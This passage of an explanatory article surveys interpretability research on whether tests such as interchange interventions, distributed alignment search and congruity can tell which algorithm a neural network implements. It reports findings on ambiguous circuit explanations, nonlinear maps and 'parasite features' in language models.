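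For the other control, Lžičař returned to the intermediate variables but let the two directions in a pair mix freely, which gave each pair four adjustable numbers instead of two. In three of the four cases, at least 99.8% of random pairs then tied with the correct pair. Only the variable for the current letter could still be distinguished, and there the best random pair had an error of about 0.006. A more flexible intervention can make a test less informative because it lets wrong hypotheses fit the same effect.

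### How many trials a claim needs

With a finite number of trials, a researcher also needs to know whether the evidence for a claim about the mechanism is strong enough. He, Wu and colleagues measure this with an information distance, which is the average evidence per trial that the best choice of experiments provides for distinguishing the real mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false.

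If two mechanisms give the same output probabilities for every input, an experiment that only sets inputs and reads outputs has the same distribution of results under both, so the information distance between the two distributions is zero. If a claim is true of only one of the mechanisms, a test that accepts it at most 5% of the time when it is false will also accept it at most 5% of the time when it is true, however many trials the researcher runs.

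If the distance D is above zero, a test that always accepts a true claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average, where α is the permitted error rate. For a 5% error rate, this is about 3/D. In the pair of networks with identical outputs described earlier, recording one interior unit provides about 0.18 units of evidence per trial, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 17 trials. Recording all four interior units reduces this to about four trials.

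Sometimes the researcher has to intervene because recording is not enough. He, Wu and colleagues studied noisy networks in which two units were hidden. Each unit has a fidelity, which is 1 if it always computes correctly and 0 if it is right only half the time. Recordings of the other units depended only on the product of the fidelities of the two hidden units. A network with hidden fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 would therefore look identical to one with 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recording. Setting one hidden unit to a chosen value once made such networks distinguishable.

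The researchers also applied the theory to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Each claim had the form "at most k attention heads are enough to carry the answer". Attention heads are parts of a transformer that move information between words. Before starting the live interventions, they recorded each claim, the candidate heads and the expected number of trials. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of the confirmed claims, the number of trials fell within the predicted range.

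The usual practice of measuring success on a fixed batch of prompts was much less reliable, because a researcher who tries many sets of heads will probably find one that does well by luck. In tests on six smaller models, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

These guarantees apply only to the claim the researcher tests. Confirming that three heads carry an answer does not show how the model computed it, so two accounts that assign those heads the same role but differ on the computation would both pass the test.

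## Can incompatible algorithms both pass interchange interventions?

They can. Interchange interventions are a stricter test than comparing logits, because the algorithm must predict the network's output after a researcher changes values inside it. But when researchers listed every possible explanation of some very small networks, different algorithms passed with perfect scores. If the method for locating an algorithm's variables is flexible enough, almost any algorithm can pass.

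### One swap on a small sum

The theory behind the test is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables, with rules for computing some variables from others. An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables a group of neurons and a function that translates those neurons' values into the variable's value. The groups cannot overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group.

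Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and we think it first computes a + b and then adds c. We choose a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, and a source input, 5 + 0 + 2. We run the network on the source, record the values of the neurons that supposedly hold a + b, and copy those values into a run on the base. If we are right, the network now adds 5 and 3. A rival hypothesis is that the network first computes b + c and then adds a. To test it, we copy the values of the neurons that supposedly hold b + c.

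| Run | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Base, 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |
| Source, 5 + 0 + 2 | 7 |
| Base with a + b from the source | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Base with b + c from the source | 1 + 2 = 3 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues note that when the base and the source are the same input, the score is ordinary accuracy, because the swap changes nothing. Swaps between different inputs are a stricter test. A network that stored every sum in a lookup table, with one neuron per input, could match the algorithm's logits exactly. But swapping its neurons could only turn on the entries for 6 and 7, so it would never give the algorithm's answer of 8.

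There are also many more swaps than inputs. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, the task is to judge whether the first two of four shapes match each other if and only if the last two do. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs but 6,561 pairs of base and source for each intermediate variable. Some of these swaps should produce an output that neither input gives. If the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square and the source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the right answer is "false" for both. Copying the result of the first comparison from the source to the base should give "true", because both comparisons are then false.

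A perfect score does not show that the network takes the algorithm's steps. Suppose a network holds a, b and c in three separate neurons and adds them all at once. If we assign the first two neurons to a + b, the swap gives 5 + 0 + 3 = 8. If we assign the last two to b + c, the swap gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Both results match the predictions, and both hypotheses score 100% on every swap, although the network never computes either partial sum. Both are arguably true at a coarse level, since addition can be grouped either way, but a researcher who tested only the first would probably report that the network adds a and b before c, which is false.

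### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such ambiguity is. They trained networks to compute logic gates, which are functions of 0s and 1s, and kept the networks small enough to search exhaustively. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

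They searched in two ways. The first started from circuits. They reduced the network to each possible subset of its neurons and connections, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every way to interpret each subset's neurons as logic gates. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many of the inputs are 1. It is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2. An interpretation is valid only if every later neuron also acts as a gate on the earlier ones. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

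The second search started from algorithms and used interchange interventions. The researchers took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and tried to align the gates with groups of neurons. After they removed redundant alignments, 159 had a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

They then repeated the searches on many networks, varying the hidden layer size, the number of gates each network had to compute at once, and the noise in the training inputs.

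| Change | Circuit interpretations | Perfect alignments |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 5 neurons per hidden layer | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| From 1 to 4 gates at once | Fewer | Fewer |
| From 4 to 6 gates at once | No significant change | No significant change |
| Noise added to the training inputs | Fewer circuits, but more interpretations overall | No significant change |

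Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to compute more with the same number of neurons were less ambiguous, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Méloux and colleagues also considered whether the ambiguity arose because they stopped training before the networks were perfect, and concluded that better training might reduce the number of explanations, but probably not to one.

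The totals leave out some circuits, because in the repeated experiments Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits that excluded more than 30% of the network. But the totals also exaggerate the problem, because they count two explanations as incompatible even if both place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a network with redundant parts could contain an algorithm twice. XOR is also an unusually easy test to pass, because it has only four distinct inputs and therefore, apart from noise, only 16 pairs of base and source.

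Circuits also seem to be ambiguous in tasks larger than these. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the full network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

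In the examples so far, each variable has its own neurons. Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the hidden state before swapping. The standard method, distributed alignment search, applies an invertible map to the hidden state, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and reverses the map. It uses gradient descent to search for the map whose swaps best reproduce the algorithm's predictions. The map is usually a rotation, which assumes that the network stores each variable along fixed directions.

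Some networks appear to store information in more complicated ways, so it is tempting to allow nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof makes a few further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as the texts given to a language model can.
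- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The three-number sum shows why this is possible. Every input has its own hidden state, so a map can give each one any code. We can make the first part of the code equal to a + b and use the rest to identify the input. After the swap, the code combines a first part of 5 with the rest of the code for 1 + 2 + 3. No ordinary input has this code, so the map can send it to any unused hidden state for which the network outputs 8. The rival algorithm passes if we choose another map that sends the swapped code to a state for which the network outputs 3. In both cases, the map computes the algorithm's answer by choosing the hidden state, and the network only has to output that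 answer.

Sutter and colleagues found that gradient descent can learn such maps in practice. When the task was comparing two pairs, a nonlinear map reached over 80% interchange accuracy on networks with random, untrained weights. In a trained network, rotations matched the algorithm well in the early layers and poorly in the third, which seemed to show where the network held its variables. This difference between layers disappeared with nonlinear maps.

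They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on indirect object identification. In this task the model must complete a sentence such as "Ann and Bob found a coin, and Bob gave it to" with the other person's name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but these models could not.

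The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage, even before training began, while rotations approached 100% only at the end. Rotations were therefore more informative here, but their score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

### Parasite features

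*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can still produce false positives, even though they cannot assign an arbitrary code to each hidden state. A linear map can join two unrelated directions in the hidden state, one that detects some property of the input and another that steers the output. The joined pair then behaves as if the network used the property to choose its output.

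Their simplest example starts with a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They imagine adding one neuron that is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's output. Suppose the model also has a coordinate for grammatical number, which is −0.5 for a singular subject, and the model writes "are" instead of "is" when this coordinate is positive. A 45° rotation replaces the two coordinates with their sum and difference, apart from a scale factor. We then copy only the sum from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man.

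| | Gender neuron | Number coordinate | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: the man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: the woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

The swap in the other direction moves the number coordinate to −1.5, and the verb stays "is". The gender neuron is disconnected, but the map has carried its signal into the number coordinate. Someone who saw only these two swaps might therefore conclude that the model uses plural verbs for women and singular verbs for men.

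Sutter and colleagues also prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions meet a simple condition. Suppose the steering direction changes the output once a hidden state passes τ or −τ, and no state starts farther than M from zero. To change the output, a state may have to move by M + τ. If the two groups of inputs are at least 2δ apart along the detecting direction, the map may therefore have to multiply differences by up to (M + τ)/2δ. It also multiplies the differences between members of the same group, which are at most s. These must stay smaller than the distance g between any state and the nearest threshold, so that a swap within a group leaves the output alone:

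s (M + τ)/2δ < g

The two directions need not have anything to do with each other. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

The researchers then looked for parasite features in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated the whole hidden state and then applied an invertible linear map to two of its coordinates. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, such maps made the subject's gender strongly control the verb's number, and the effect held on sentences not used to find the maps. The model's ordinary outputs contradict this false rule, so it is unlikely to mislead anyone.

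Their second example is more worrying because it concerns a plausible hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B is a language model that solves over 99% of two-digit additions, and a published benchmark had proposed that it uses a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying that variable from 18 + 11 = 29, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 = 91, which does, should change 91 to 81. A search over rotations did not find such a variable. A search over the slightly more flexible maps did, and swaps made with those maps produced the predicted answers on new sums with high accuracy.

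To interpret the map, the researchers moved hidden states around the plane formed by its two coordinates. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the perpendicular diagonal controlled whether the answer rose or fell by 10. In a genuine case, where the subject's grammatical number controls the verb's, the direction that separated the inputs was not perpendicular to the one that changed the output, and each sentence already lay in the region for its own verb.

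They also ablated the plane. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after ablating random planes. If digits are equally likely, 45% of two-digit sums need a carry in the ones column, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should make far more mistakes. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components could have compensated for the ablation. The result is also consistent with the model representing the carry somewhere else, perhaps nonlinearly.

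The same carry direction could be combined with directions that changed the answer by amounts other than 10. Another test used a review's topic, food or entertainment, to control its apparent sentiment. Because such combinations were easy to find, high interchange accuracy alone is weak evidence for a linear feature.

### Ways to make the test stricter

One response is to allow only simple maps. This would have prevented the false positive for carrying, because rotations did not find the variable. But the gender example needs only a rotation, so this restriction reduces the risk of false positives but doesn't eliminate it. Simple maps can also miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. In their paper on nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the restriction based on what the researcher has reason to believe about how the network stores the variable.

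Testing on new inputs helps detect maps that memorise. When the researchers trained a nonlinear map for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which a test on familiar names alone would have missed. But the parasite features for agreement and addition worked on new inputs, because the directions they join are real and general, even though the network doesn't connect them.

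It also helps to change the parts of the network that are irrelevant according to the explanation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared over thirty measures of an explanation's validity on ten systems with known explanations, including a simulated gas, a computer processor and a compiled transformer. They also built six pairs of valid and invalid explanations that are hard to tell apart by looking at ordinary behaviour. Interchange accuracy detected the invalid explanation in only two of the six pairs.

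Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. It applies random interventions and measures how far the system's variables then differ from the explanation's predictions. Some of these interventions add noise to variables that the explanation leaves out, and without them the measure missed two of the six. About 30 interventions were enough for most of the systems, but rarer errors take more to detect. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share of inputs on which the explanation is wrong.

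In the gender example, this kind of test would expose the false rule that the sum alone determines the verb. A sum of 0.5 gives "are" when the difference is −0.5 and "is" when the difference is 1.5, so the difference matters too. The test would be harder to apply to the carry in Llama, because the rest of the hidden state also contains the digits, which are supposed to affect the answer. A researcher would first have to specify where the model stores them. Méloux and colleagues also warn that their measure does not stop a researcher from making a map complicated enough to pass.

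A different response is to accept several explanations. In their study of logic gates, Méloux and colleagues note that this may be reasonable if each explanation predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Another option is to choose the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this did not narrow the candidates to one. They also doubt that needing one more neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

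Whether several explanations are acceptable depends on what we want them for. The parasite feature for carrying is good enough for changing Llama's answers by 10. But predicting when the model will make mistakes requires the variable it normally uses, and the ablation suggests that the parasite feature is not that variable.

### Different circuits for one computation

Finding several circuits does not always mean there are several mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June 2026, tests this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, predicting D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, and extracted three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in total.

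They extracted each circuit by removing connections one at a time and keeping those whose removal changed the output most. Circuits for different bands contained different connections, and circuits for rare words were larger. It would be natural to conclude that the models process rare and common words differently, but three further results count against this:

- Connections found only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands.
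- In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuit's performance.
- Interchange interventions showed that the model could use internal values from one frequency band in place of those from another.

Repeated extractions from the same band also produced different circuits, so much of the variation came from the extraction method. When many connections are redundant, a small change in the inputs can change which ones the method keeps.

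A finding of no difference is convincing only if the tests could have detected one. The study therefore included small transformers trained to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the transfer test could reliably detect an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit on its own band, depending on model size, but it could have missed smaller advantages. The study also did not test whether the models treat words differently at particular positions or within a single component.

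When evaluating a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the extraction method removed. Doing this raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between the circuits. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, again finding different circuits that worked across bands.

These results make part of the ambiguity in the XOR networks less troubling, because two circuits may be different samples from one redundant mechanism. But redundancy does not resolve the ambiguity when two different algorithms both pass, as they did for XOR.

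### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing among candidate algorithms by asking only whether two networks run the same one. Their test, called congruity, relies on the idea that if two networks share an algorithm, we should not be able to tell their variants apart by their hidden states. It works as follows:

1. Make variants of networks A and B by changing components that do not contribute to the task.
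2. Measure how well a linear map can turn the hidden states of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether A is closer to its own variant than to B, and whether B is closer to its own variant than to A.
4. Repeat with new variants and record how often each network is closer to its own variant.

If the networks share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time. The score is 1 − |x + y − 1|, where x is the fraction of the time that the first network is closer to its own variant, and y is the same fraction for the second. The score is 1 when both fractions are 0.5, 0.2 when both are 0.9, and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variant.

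The earlier scores of 0.43 among sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, for the hand-built permutation detectors, correspond to shares of about 79% and more than 99%. Variants of the same algorithm scored much higher. The test therefore separated individual algorithms and showed which were related.

Sun and Toneva then applied the test to indirect object identification in pretrained language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, and that the Pythia models share a different one. The congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. However, two of the smaller Pythia models scored higher than expected against a GPT-2 model, and this is unexplained.

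If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that shares its algorithm. Sun and Toneva also used it to compare how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all words and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. This fits the idea that predicting these symbols depends mostly on grammar.

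Sun and Toneva support the method by proving that similarity between hidden states limits how different two algorithms can be, and vice versa. But the limits are loose when very different networks can implement the same algorithm. The method can also give the wrong answer if a network's own variants differ too much, or if a network with another algorithm happens to have similar hidden states. And because it compares hidden states without changing them, it may count information that neither network uses.

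Congruity still depends on finding circuits. Sun and Toneva made variants of GPT-2 and Pythia by changing components outside the circuits that earlier researchers had identified. If those circuits left out something important, some of the variants may no longer run the original algorithm.
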